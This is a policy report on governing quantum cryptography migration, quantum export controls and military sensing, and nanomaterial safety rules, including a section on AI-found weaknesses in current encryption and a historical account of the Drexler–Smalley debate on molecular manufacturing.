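The draft of an annual budget needs only months of secrecy, so it is not yet in danger. But Murphy argues that the period of threat has already begun for personal health data and for military secrets that must be kept for as long as a fighter jet stays in service. The inequality is hard to use for planning because nobody knows Z, and most of the official timetables amount to a guess at it.

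### Standards and timetables

The leading replacements come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which chose them in an open international competition. In August 2024 it published three standards: ML-KEM for key exchange, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on lattices, while SLH-DSA uses hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. SLH-DSA should therefore remain secure if someone finds a way to break lattice methods. In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes, as a backup in case ML-KEM is broken. It has also been preparing a standard for Falcon, a lattice method with shorter signatures.

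The main timetables differ in how far they make the new standards compulsory:

| Timetable | Main dates | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Federal agencies, for their most sensitive systems |
| US rules for national security systems | New purchases from 1 January 2027, all systems by 2035 | Agencies that own such systems and, through contracts, their suppliers |
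| NIST transition report, October 2026 | Old methods discouraged after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 | Federal agencies; others follow it by choice or contract |
| EU roadmap | High-priority systems by 2030, medium-risk ones by 2035 | Nobody directly |
| G7 advice to the financial sector, January 2026 | Systems with the highest impact first | Nobody |

The American order is the strictest of these. Under the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), each agency must name an official to lead its migration and submit a plan. By 19 December 2026, officials must propose a rule that would require certain government contractors to meet the standards by the end of 2030. Private owners of power grids and other critical infrastructure get help with planning but no deadline. The previous target for the whole government was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026), and the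 order brings it forward only for the most important systems.

NIST's timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable encryption was soon out of date. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the agency's approach, and the press reported the dates in late October. RSA and elliptic curves would be "deprecated" after 2030 at every approved key size, which NIST uses to mean that people may still use them at their own risk (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Quantum-vulnerable cryptography would be banned after 2035 (EconoTimes, 2026, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*). Five weeks after those reports, NIST announced that it would soon publish a more aggressive schedule, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

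The EU has a roadmap for adopting post-quantum encryption, but no specific law enforces it. In the legal study *Q-Day and the international legal order* (July 2026), Truby and Baysal do not expect such a law during the current European Parliament. They point out that EU rules already require "state of the art" security from many companies, and regulators may come to read this as including post-quantum encryption. Companies without it could then be fined under data protection law.

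China is writing its own standards. Truby and Baysal report that its State Cryptography Administration is developing post-quantum algorithms and that Chinese law requires government-approved encryption for state secrets and critical data. China has also invested heavily in quantum key exchange, which needs special equipment. Truby and Baysal warn of "PQC sovereignty", where each bloc trusts only its own post-quantum cryptography (PQC) and multinational firms have to build several versions into every product.

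China's caution is understandable because the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the encryption rules for American national security systems, also breaks other countries' codes. Soghoian writes that many cryptographers mistrust it. Some variety is also useful, since a flaw in one family of algorithms would then not expose everyone. But two systems with no modern method in common may fall back on an old one. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) are working on voluntary standards that would help different systems work together.

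Large technology companies are moving faster than most governments. Google has set itself a deadline of 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). On 2 December, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly supported a faster transition (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A few firms run most browsers and cloud services, so their updates reach users worldwide. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic on its network already used post-quantum key exchange.

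That is real progress, but on the easy part of the migration. Digital signatures lagged far behind, as did equipment that rarely gets updates, such as industrial controllers and bank terminals. The June order gave NIST, which wrote the standards, until the end of 2027 just to complete a trial migration on some of its own systems.

### Countries that cannot afford to migrate

In 2024 the White House put the cost of migrating the federal government at about $7.1 billion by 2035. Murphy expects the worldwide total to reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Rich countries can absorb this. He sees only three options for many poorer ones, all of them bad:

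- leave their systems open to attack
- take critical systems off the internet
- pay for the migration by cutting other state functions.

The third could be very harsh. Murphy cites a World Bank finding that in the 22 most indebted countries, half the population cannot afford the minimum diet needed for lasting health.

Murphy instead proposes international aid, starting with audits to find which systems use vulnerable encryption, followed by training and then money for the migration itself. The order makes sense because a government cannot budget for a replacement until it knows what it has to replace. He prefers international institutions as funders because one country's aid programme can disappear when its politics change. For example, an earlier proposal he cites assigned much of this work to the US Agency for International Development, which the American government closed in 2025.

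The brief probably overstates how stark the choice is. A ministry that uses a commercial browser and cloud service will get much of the new encryption through routine updates, at little or no extra cost. The expensive part is replacing encryption in systems a country built or bought for itself, such as identity cards, tax systems and payment networks. Citizens depend most on these systems, so there is still a case for aid, but it may cost less than a full migration. Murphy does not estimate the cost for poorer countries, which is another reason to start with audits.

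Richer countries have a selfish reason to help poorer ones replace outdated encryption. Truby and Baysal describe a weakest-link problem, in which one jurisdiction's outdated encryption undermines the security of others. For example, an eavesdropper can attack an embassy cable or a bank transfer at whichever end has weaker protection.

### What international law says about a sudden break

Truby and Baysal use "Q-Day" for the moment when a quantum computer can break widely used encryption in practice. They conclude that if a state's intelligence service secretly reached that point and began reading another government's diplomatic messages, this would probably not count as unlawful intervention, because intervention requires coercion and secretly reading a government's messages does not coerce it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, generally does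 not treat espionage as illegal in itself.

The answer changes if the state uses the same machine to get into a power grid's controls and shut it down. This could count as a use of force or even an armed attack, because the legal classification depends on the consequences, not the tool. During a war, decrypting the enemy's battlefield messages would be part of the fighting, subject to the usual laws of war.

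The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention) is the most relevant treaty for dealing with criminals. Article 6 requires members to outlaw the misuse of certain hacking tools, which might one day include illicit access to a quantum computer that can break encryption. The convention also helps police forces cooperate after a crime. Human rights law requires surveillance to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, but contains no explicit duty to keep encryption up to date. None of these instruments requires a state to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption. Export licences for quantum hardware might delay some buyers, but they do not protect encrypted data.

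Some lawyers think the existing rules are general enough and that governments lack only political will and the ability to prove who was responsible. Truby and Baysal concede that this has "real force", but reply that the most disruptive uses, above all mass decryption for intelligence, fall below every threshold in the current rules. They want coordinated standards and migration dates, as well as new legal instruments or agreed norms.

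The gap in rules on spying probably exists because governments want it. The states most likely to be first to build a quantum computer that can break encryption would also gain the most from using it. A ban would also be almost impossible to verify, since decrypting a copied file leaves no trace with the victim. States are much more likely to agree on migrating to quantum-resistant encryption, because every state wants protection from the others.

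The United Nations could start this work through the permanent Global Mechanism on cyber security, which governments agreed by consensus to create in July 2025. The Mechanism is open to all UN members and follows a series of temporary working groups. It inherits a directory of national contacts for use in a cyber crisis and 11 voluntary norms from earlier talks, including one that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. One of its groups works on helping countries build capacity. The Mechanism could therefore recommend common migration dates, organise support for audits, or give governments a way to warn each other about newly discovered weaknesses.

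It cannot make any of this compulsory, and it works by consensus. Truby and Baysal found that the working group that preceded it had paid little attention to quantum issues.

### Weaknesses found by AI

Every timetable described so far was based on the assumption that the threat to today's encryption is a quantum computer, and the introduction to the White House order mentions no other threat. But the mathematical problems behind public-key encryption are only believed to be hard. A mathematical discovery could make one of them easier to solve on an ordinary computer, and AI systems began to make such discoveries in late 2026.

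On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

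Finding a weakness in encryption does not necessarily let anyone read people's messages. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

The remedy is the same because, according to the companies, NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migration by several years, to the first half of 2027. In Mosca's terms, Z is now the time until a quantum computer or a mathematical attack arrives, whichever comes first. Engineers can follow the progress of quantum hardware, but a mathematical attack needs no special machine and could come without public warning, so a forecast built around one technology can miss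 a threat from another.

In separate research published on 30 November, Anthropic reported a method that weakens the mathematics behind the new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA without breaking them in practice. Otto quotes the company as being "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use.

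Migration should still go ahead without delay, because the known problems are in the old methods, but systems should avoid relying on one algorithm. A system can combine an old and a new key exchange, so that an attacker has to break both. Ivezic notes that NIST's October report confirms a route to official approval for such combinations. Designers can also make algorithms easy to replace, which the industry calls crypto-agility, since backups such as HQC and SLH-DSA are useful only in systems that can switch to them.

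Deciding who should learn about a weakness, and when, is harder. Publishing the methods before people have migrated would help attackers, so the companies had good reason to withhold them. They also argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But Soghoian objects that the secrecy has left the public and most experts with only hints, and that panic could cause a rushed migration that takes important systems down.

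The international problem is more serious, because no rule required the companies to tell any government other than their own, or required Washington to pass the details on. US intelligence services may therefore know about a weakness in encryption used worldwide. Truby and Baysal's analysis suggests that exploiting it to spy would probably not break international law. There is no sign that this has happened, but other governments would still be unwise to rely on that encryption, and they cannot decide what to replace first without knowing what is weak. A confidential channel for such warnings would serve them better than full publication, but it is unlikely for now because it would have to include countries that the United States regards as adversaries.

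### The five questions

These measures are narrow but well chosen. They protect data and do not restrict the building or use of quantum computers. Governance gaps remain in decryption by states for intelligence purposes and in how AI developers find and handle cryptographic weaknesses.

Membership matters less for encryption standards than for a treaty, because any country or firm can adopt NIST's published standards without joining anything or asking permission. The cost still prevents some from doing so. China is the most important state developing its own standards instead.

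The only firm deadlines among these timetables are American and apply to federal agencies, with contractors likely to follow. The EU and G7 texts are not binding, and the companies' dates are voluntary.

In the United States, agencies submit their plans to the White House, the NSA must report to the president every year on national security systems, and a NIST programme validates encryption products. No international body checks countries' progress. Outsiders can still observe more than they can with most measures on AI or weapons, because anyone who connects to a public website can tell whether it offers post-quantum key exchange. Researchers could compare countries this way, but they couldn't see internal government networks.

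The measures can still protect most data before any harm occurs, as intended, but they come too late for secrets that someone has already copied and that will still matter when the old encryption fails.

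## Export controls and arms control for quantum technology

Export controls try to limit access to quantum computers, whereas replacing old encryption protects a country's data without limiting that access. These controls have become the main binding law on quantum technology. They grew recently because Russia blocked a common list and other governments then wrote closely matching lists of their own. No treaty specifically governs how a state may use a quantum computer or sensor it already has.

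### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Russian block

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. It dates from 1995, according to Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024). Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of Europe, but not China. They keep one list of military items and another of dual-use goods and technologies. According to SIPRI, such lists are politically but not legally binding on members.

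The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement meet in Vienna and decide by consensus, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. This process is slow even without a dispute. Listing a new technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

Wassenaar's control lists already covered some quantum devices because the lists describe goods by what they can do. Krelina explains that a sensor above a certain precision needs a licence whether or not it uses quantum effects. Quantum computers fitted the existing entries less well, so members proposed new ones for them and their components. Russia blocked these proposals in late 2023. It was a target of many members' export controls after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it presumably saw little reason to help improve them.

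The other members then went ahead without it. France adopted national controls on quantum computing in February 2024 and Britain followed in March. By the end of July, *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), a list kept by Germany's research network DFN, also included Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. The United States adopted its controls in September. CSIS quotes Norway as saying it joined because controls work only if "as many countries as possible" adopt the same ones.

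The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) requires a licence to export a listed quantum item to any country that lacks equivalent controls on that item. This gives other countries a reason to match the American controls. Officials normally approve licence applications for exports to a group of close partners, normally refuse them for a group that includes China and Russia, and judge the rest case by case.

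The European Union took longer. Seven of its members had their own lists, which could differ in wording, legal form and coverage, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Updates Dual-Use Control List*. In November 2025 the EU published a common list that, for the first time, included items whose control had been blocked at Wassenaar. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* lists quantum computers, low-temperature electronics and cooling systems among the additions.

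### Two machines and the British thresholds

The UK Government's *Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* state the technical limits most clearly. As first adopted, the limits combine the number of working qubits that a machine can control and connect with the error rate of a basic operation called a controlled-NOT, or C-NOT. This operation flips one qubit if another is in state 1. Programs string together long chains of such operations, so small errors add up. At an error rate of 0.1%, a chain of 1,000 operations runs without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

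| Working qubits | An exporter needs a licence if the C-NOT error rate is |
|---|---|
| Under 34 | No licence under this entry |
| 34–99 | 0.01% or less |
| 100–199 | 0.1% or less |
| 200–349 | 0.2% or less |
| 350–499 | 0.3% or less |
| 500–699 | 0.4% or less |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% or less |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any rate |

Whether a quantum computer needs an export licence depends on both its number of qubits and its error rate. A machine with 150 qubits and an error rate of 0.2% does not need one, because the controls cover machines of that size only if their error rate is no more than 0.1%. A machine with 250 qubits and the same error rate needs a licence for any destination. Qubit chips, control parts and measuring devices specially designed for the 250-qubit machine also need a licence, as does the technical know-how for developing or making those parts, even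 if the seller only emails it.

The first machine's owner may still need a licence for the equipment around it. Many quantum computers work only at temperatures close to absolute zero, and the regulations list the supporting equipment separately:

- refrigerators (cryostats) that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at or below 0.1 kelvin, a tenth of a degree above absolute zero, for more than 48 hours
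- very low-noise amplifiers for reading out qubits, designed to work below 1 kelvin
- chips designed to run at 4.5 kelvin or colder
- test equipment for wafers at least 100 mm wide at those temperatures
- highly purified silicon and germanium, from which some makers build qubits.

If the 150-qubit computer's refrigerator is above the limit, shipping a spare requires a licence even though shipping the computer did not.

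The regulations exempt quantum annealers, which are specialised machines for optimisation problems. The entry for quantum computers also does not address foreign customers who rent time over the internet on a machine that stays in Britain. This seems a significant omission, because customers can get the results of a calculation without owning the hardware.

The threshold of 34 qubits is surprisingly low. A full description of 34 qubits takes about 17 billion numbers, which a large ordinary server can hold in memory, so the server could simulate anything a machine of that size can do. The lowest recent estimate of the number of qubits needed to break a common form of encryption is roughly 19,000, over 500 times the threshold. According to Krelina, researchers and companies complained that governments had adopted the controls without fully explaining them.

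The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained why its controls consider both the number of qubits and their error rate. The number shows how well engineers can build and connect a large system, and the error rate shows how good the qubits are. A small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to enlarge than a big one with poor qubits, while larger machines can tolerate more errors because they have spare qubits for correcting them. The controls are therefore meant to cover progress towards a dangerous machine long before anyone has built one. The argument is coherent, but it means that nearly everything the controls cover today is harmless in itself.

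### Effects on trade, research and China

There are more predictions than measurements of the controls' effects. DFN expected the controls to hurt international research, development and sales. Krelina reports that differences between national rules have left companies and researchers unsure what they may share. This is a particular problem for universities, many of which struggle to tell which exchanges of quantum knowledge need permission.

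Under American law, giving controlled know-how to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. More than half of the degrees in quantum information science at American universities go to temporary residents. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that requiring individual licences for people from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress in the field, so it gave employers a general permission instead. In return, employers must report every year on who has access, and within 30 days when one of these employees leaves. The government can still require a licence in a particular case.

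The controls have not stopped China from running a very large quantum programme. It had announced $15.3 billion in public funding by mid-2025, about twice the American figure, and its quantum communication network was some 12,000 kilometres long. But announced funding is a poor guide to progress, and neither figure shows how fast China would have moved with free access to Western equipment. The controls on refrigerators and other parts may well hurt China more than those on finished computers, because few suppliers make these parts. The controls on parts also give China a reason to develop its own versions.

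China has responded with similar rules, and since late 2024 its exporters have needed licences for quantum computers, cryogenic equipment and quantum communication hardware. The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese quantum firms. Either government can now cut off suppliers in both countries from their markets.

Observers disagree about how much the Western systems differ. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that describes them as largely harmonised but legally separate. Kop (2026), in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, sees "diverging thresholds and licence practices" that could split allied markets. Both can be partly right, since two governments may adopt the same control list and still treat the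 same licence application differently.

### Sensors, submarines and other military uses

Krelina does not expect quantum technology to produce new classes of weapons by itself. Its military value will come from improving existing systems, often by replacing one component, such as a clock or a receiver, with a better one. This makes quantum technology hard to regulate as a separate kind of weapon.

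Navigation is among the nearest-term uses of quantum sensors. Jamming of satellite signals reportedly affected more than 40,000 flights in Eastern Europe over six months. A quantum sensor can help an aircraft find its position without satellites by measuring small local variations in the Earth's magnetic field and comparing them with a map. In early 2025 the company Q-CTRL reported that its magnetic system performed up to 50 times better than conventional navigation by motion sensors. At that point, nobody had publicly demonstrated a complete navigation system based on quantum motion sensors. Magnetic and gravity maps may become as security-sensitive as satellite images, because quantum magnetic and gravity sensors are of little use for navigation without them.

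The most alarming claim is that quantum sensors will make submarines detectable anywhere in the ocean. Submarines with nuclear missiles deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all and so cannot escape retaliation. If one side could track the other's submarines, it might be tempted to strike first in a crisis, and the other side might fire early for fear of losing them.

Krelina finds it unlikely that foreseeable quantum sensors could detect submarines across a whole sea. An ordinary magnetic detector can sense a submarine at several hundred metres, and the best superconducting ones at a few kilometres. In theory, a quantum magnetometer could reach about 10 kilometres. A sensor with that range covers about 314 square kilometres, so it would take more than 11,000 of them, even with no overlap, to cover the roughly 3.5 million square kilometres of the South China Sea. Satellites could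 cover more area, but their sensors would lack the necessary sensitivity and resolution.

Short-range detection is still useful near coasts and in narrow straits. In April 2025 China demonstrated a quantum magnetometer on a drone, which could help find submarines in shallow water. Quantum technology also benefits submarines, because better navigation would let them stay deep for longer, and decoys are improving too. Krelina is similarly doubtful about quantum radar, which remains largely impractical at radio frequencies, though enthusiasts have promoted it as a way to detect stealth aircraft.

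### What arms control could offer

A ban on military quantum sensors would be very hard to define. The same instrument can survey rock for a mining company or search for a submarine, and Krelina expects attempts to separate civilian from military development to fail. His primer concentrates on more modest steps:

- States could share sensor data with each other, run joint field trials and let others check how they calibrate their instruments.
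- Conferences that review existing treaties, including those on chemical and biological weapons, could examine what quantum technology changes.
- A new institution, independent of any one country or alliance, could monitor the risks to peace and security.

The first of these addresses the real danger that a government might overestimate a rival's sensors and act out of fear. Two countries that tested a sensor together would at least know what that model could do. But navies keep the range of their best detectors secret, and a state would hardly want to prove that its own submarines are easy to find. Joint trials of civilian instruments, such as gravity sensors, seem a more realistic start.

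Quantum sensors might also help inspectors. Krelina mentions detecting secret nuclear tests from space and protecting the data that treaty members exchange. Experts at a workshop in The Hague in November 2024 recommended studying uses in nuclear and chemical weapons verification. There are few systematic comparisons with existing methods, so these uses are not yet a reason to expect stronger treaties.

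### From the Security Council to Évian

The highest political forums have taken up quantum technology, but mostly just to discuss it. In 2026 Sabrina Maniscalco, head of the quantum software company Algorithmiq, addressed a UN Security Council session on the subject. Her speech, which the company published as *What the Future of Quantum Technology Means for Global Security*, urged states to move to quantum-safe encryption in phases, agree early on which uses are stabilising, and widen access to training and equipment. The Council is not known to have taken any decision as a result.

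In June 2025, the G7 adopted a Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies at Kananaskis, Canada, created a working group, and announced voluntary research calls and policy dialogues. Kop notes that the vision has no timelines, benchmarks or way to enforce members' commitments. In May 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a recommendation on responsible quantum technology, which Kop describes as the first intergovernmental standard of its kind.

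Writing before the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, Kop argued that another statement of values would change little. He wanted the working group to produce five things, each with a deadline and a responsible institution: common dates for replacing encryption, a study of weak points in supply chains, a plan for technical standards, shared guidance on export controls and a report on market power. The last proposal draws on a policy brief in which he and Tracey Forrest argue that, without deliberate choices, the benefits of quantum technology will go to firms and states that already have the money, computing power and talent. It is unclear whether the leaders at Évian took up any of this.

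*The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* (Kop, 2026) proposes a test for export controls. A control should restrict trade as little as possible while still giving enough security and preserving innovation. The paper warns that too much secrecy discourages publication and new companies, while too little gives away capabilities that are slow to regain. The American permission for foreign researchers would arguably pass the test, since reporting gives officials some oversight and is much less burdensome than individual licences. The 34-qubit threshold is harder to judge, because its benefit depends on a forecast. But Kop designed the test for the United States and its allies, and it could not by itself produce rules that China would accept.

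In *The UN Has Passed a Resolution to Make AI Safer*, Krause (2024) prefers a universal forum and asks the General Assembly to extend its March 2024 resolution on safe AI, which more than 120 states backed, to quantum computing and communication. The extension would be soft law, but nearly every country would have a say in it.

A common objection is that early rules could freeze an immature field. Engineers are still testing several kinds of qubit, and Krelina thinks it is unclear which will succeed, so a law written around one design could steer money towards the wrong one or soon become irrelevant. Krause also raises a security objection, that restraint would give an advantage to a rival less concerned with human rights. He replies that governing the technology will be much harder once governments and companies have built and deployed it. Kop agrees that most of the promised machines do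 not exist, but thinks this is the best reason to act while the field can still be shaped.

The objection is serious against detailed technical limits, but much weaker against joint sensor trials or common dates for adopting new encryption, which leave engineers free to choose any design. Yet governments have already adopted detailed technical limits in their export controls, often for the same security reasons that make them wary of international rules.

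### The five questions

Export controls on quantum technology are precise in scope, but they govern who can obtain the technology, not how they use it. An official may ask about a buyer's plans before granting a licence, but a state that builds its own quantum computer needs no licence and can use it to read other countries' messages. Because the controls don't govern use, military quantum sensing also falls largely outside them, although the laws of war still apply to attacks that rely on it.

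The Wassenaar Arrangement is poorly suited to these controls because its members include a state that blocked them but not China, one of their main targets. National controls avoid the veto but apply only in supplier countries that choose to adopt them. They impose legal duties on exporters, unlike the G7 and OECD texts, which impose no legal duties.

National licensing offices and customs services check compliance with export controls on quantum technology. No international body inspects quantum computers or sensors, and states are not required to tell each other what they have built.

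The controls are meant to apply well before the technology can cause harm, but their technical thresholds will quickly become outdated. As ordinary commercial machines pass them, governments will have to raise the thresholds or require licences for routine sales. With Wassenaar blocked, each government has to make that change separately, so control lists that match today could diverge.

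## Nanomaterial safety rules and whether they reach molecular manufacturing

Governments have detailed rules for nanomaterials because companies already sell them and people can breathe them in. They have written no international rule for molecular manufacturing, which would build products by placing molecules at chosen positions. Some rules made for other purposes might still apply to the machines that would do this, or at least to their products. How much those rules would cover depends on whether they regulate a substance, a machine or a purpose.

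### Safety tests for very small particles

Small particles have far more surface area than the same amount of material in one piece. A metal cube one centimetre wide has a surface area of 6 square centimetres. Cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide, the same metal would have 600 square metres. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, which helps explain why nanoparticles can be more toxic than the same substance in bulk. Nanoparticles can also make ordinary safety tests unreliable. In a test on fish, for example, the particles may clump together and sink, so the fish absorb a different dose from the one the laboratory records.

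The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, took this up in 2006. According to Nanowerk's *Manufactured nanomaterials* (2008), its chemicals committee agreed on a programme of work that year and created a Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials to carry it out. In 2013 the OECD adopted a recommendation on safety testing, which Argentina, Brazil and Bulgaria have also joined. It asks governments to do five things:

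- apply their existing chemical laws to nanomaterials, with changes where necessary
- use the OECD's Test Guidelines and its rules on good laboratory practice
- keep the Test Guidelines up to date
- use and improve a set of technical tools annexed to the recommendation
- publish safety data.

The recommendation is not legally binding, but companies have some financial incentive to use the tests. Under a separate, binding OECD decision, governments accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed the Test Guidelines and the rules on good laboratory practice. A company that uses another method may have to pay for testing again.

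New tests take years to develop. The working party first checks whether an existing method suits nanomaterials. If none does, a country can propose a project to the national coordinators of the test programme, and experts then develop the method. The OECD (2025) counted 15 projects finished between 2017 and 2024, and another 15 in progress. The finished methods measure properties including particle size, surface area and whether particles stay dispersed in water. Methods for measuring dustiness and how fast particles dissolve were still unfinished.

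In the same report, 14 governments and the EU answered a survey about the recommendation. Ten of the 15 said that the tests did not yet cover everything they needed, with gaps in areas such as human health, exposure and what happens to particles in the environment. All 15 said they had adapted their chemical laws to nanomaterials. Japan was among them, although its main chemical law treats a substance the same way whatever its particle size. Its government instead asks companies for voluntary reports on nanomaterials.

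Some of the gaps are closing. In December 2025 the OECD published new guidance on preparing samples and measuring doses. The Dutch public health institute RIVM (2026) welcomes a wider shift in the OECD's work, from studying fresh particles in a laboratory to studying how they dissolve, clump or react after release. Scientists have described these changes for more than a decade, but regulators still rarely take them into account. RIVM wants guidance on testing aged particles, which are closer to what people and wildlife encounter.

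Progress depends largely on which countries will pay for the experts. The OECD's secretariat has proposed holding the next full review of the recommendation in ten years, or sooner if the field changes enough. Governments need time to put new tests into practice, but ten years is a long wait when two-thirds of respondents already see gaps.

### Early4AdMa, a screening tool for new materials

Since tests arrive slowly, it helps to spot a problem material early. The OECD's *Early Awareness and Action System for advanced materials (Early4AdMa)* (2023) sets out a way to do so. Advanced materials, in the OECD's working description, are materials that people design to have new or better properties or structures. Ideally a group of experts from government, industry and universities assesses one while it is still in development or early use. In an optional first round they give it one to five points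 on each of five items:

- Novelty: how new the risk is
- Exposure: how much of the material will reach people or the environment
- Severity: how bad the harm could be
- Scope: how many people or how large an area it could affect
- Immediacy: how soon it could matter

A total of 5 to 9 is green and normally needs no follow-up, 10 to 15 is yellow, and 16 or more is red. The experts also consider sustainability and whether current law covers the material. If they find cause for concern, they move to a second round of more detailed questions on health, the environment, regulation and sustainability. A "yes" always signals a possible problem, and the experts should answer "yes" if they have an indication of one, even without proof.

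That is a sensible response to thin evidence, but simply adding the scores is a poor way to find rare, catastrophic risks. A material with the worst possible score for severity and the lowest for everything else totals 9, which is green. The experts can overrule the total, and inadequate legal coverage counts as a clear need for action whatever the score.

The OECD tried earlier versions of Early4AdMa on MXenes, a family of very thin layered compounds, and on an insulation mat for buildings. In November 2024 an OECD workshop examined its use for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, according to the Nanotechnology Industries Association. Early4AdMa's advice to regulators is not binding.

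### ISO standards and European chemical law

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a nanotechnology committee, ISO/TC 229, in 2005. The committee writes voluntary standards on vocabulary, measurement methods and the handling of nanomaterials at work. The OECD cooperates with the committee, and China takes part in its work although it has not joined the OECD recommendation. Governments that disagree about regulation can therefore still use the same measurement methods.

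The EU has the strongest regional rules. Under REACH, its main chemical law, companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it before selling it. Since 2020 they have also had to give separate information on any nanoforms, which are versions of the substance made of nanoparticles. Authorities can then restrict any dangerous nanoforms. The OECD's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026) records that in October 2024 the EU classified certain long, multi-walled carbon tubes, including some nanotubes, as carcinogens. The EU has also banned titanium dioxide, a white colouring that contains nanoparticles, as a food additive.

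Enforcement has been less thorough. German authorities reviewed the nanomaterial rules in REACH five years after they took effect and found that some necessary test methods were missing and that companies often didn't update old registrations because nothing required them to. The European Chemicals Agency had checked only a few registrations of nanoforms. A company that buys an ordinary substance and turns it into a nanoform does not have to register the nanoform, so regulators may never learn of it. The European Commission had planned to propose a revision of REACH in December 2025.

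European laws also define nanomaterials differently, so a powder can be a nanomaterial under one law but not another. In 2022 the European Commission revised its recommended common definition, but the European Parliament rejected an attempt to bring food law into line with it.

The United States relies more on case-by-case review. Its Environmental Protection Agency has reviewed almost 300 notices of new nanoscale chemicals since 2005. The agency typically allows manufacture under conditions, such as requiring protective equipment for workers and prohibiting releases into rivers or lakes.

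### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

Molecular manufacturing has a separate history. In a 1959 lecture the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", tiny machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) replaced this picture with something closer to a factory. It would work roughly as follows:

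1. The factory sorts simple molecules, such as acetylene, from its supply.
2. It attaches a molecule to the tip of a tool and leaves a reactive end exposed.
3. In a vacuum, where there are no stray molecules to interfere, the tool presses that end against a chosen spot on the workpiece. A chemical bond forms there and nowhere else.
4. The tool pulls away and collects another load.
5. Other machines join the tiny parts into larger ones, stage by stage, until the product is big enough to use.

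The third step is called mechanosynthesis, which means directing chemical reactions by mechanically positioning the molecules involved. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins in living cells, are a partial precedent because they join small molecules in a programmed order. But they work in water, build only protein chains and rely on random motion to bring them materials. They show that molecular machines can build things, but they don't show that a factory of the kind Drexler proposed would work.

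Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought molecular manufacturing would not work. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. The first, which he called the "fat fingers" problem, was that controlling a reaction would require holding many atoms at once, and the space is too small for that many manipulators. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that atoms would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

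Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said a tool needs to hold only one reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. In their published exchange of December 2003, Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. He said enzymes can control reactions precisely, but they need water, and water-based chemistry cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his designs worked in a vacuum and did not use enzymes.

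Smalley's objection relied on fingers that were not part of Drexler's design, but Drexler could not show an experiment in which the design worked. The physicist Richard Jones later objected that constant thermal motion and strong surface forces make stiff gears and bearings poorly suited to the nanoscale. The fairest verdict at the time was probably that of a US National Research Council committee, which concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and recommended experiments. Ben Snodin, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, has since guessed that there is a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible in principle, a wide range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

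### Cheap weapons, arms races and self-replication

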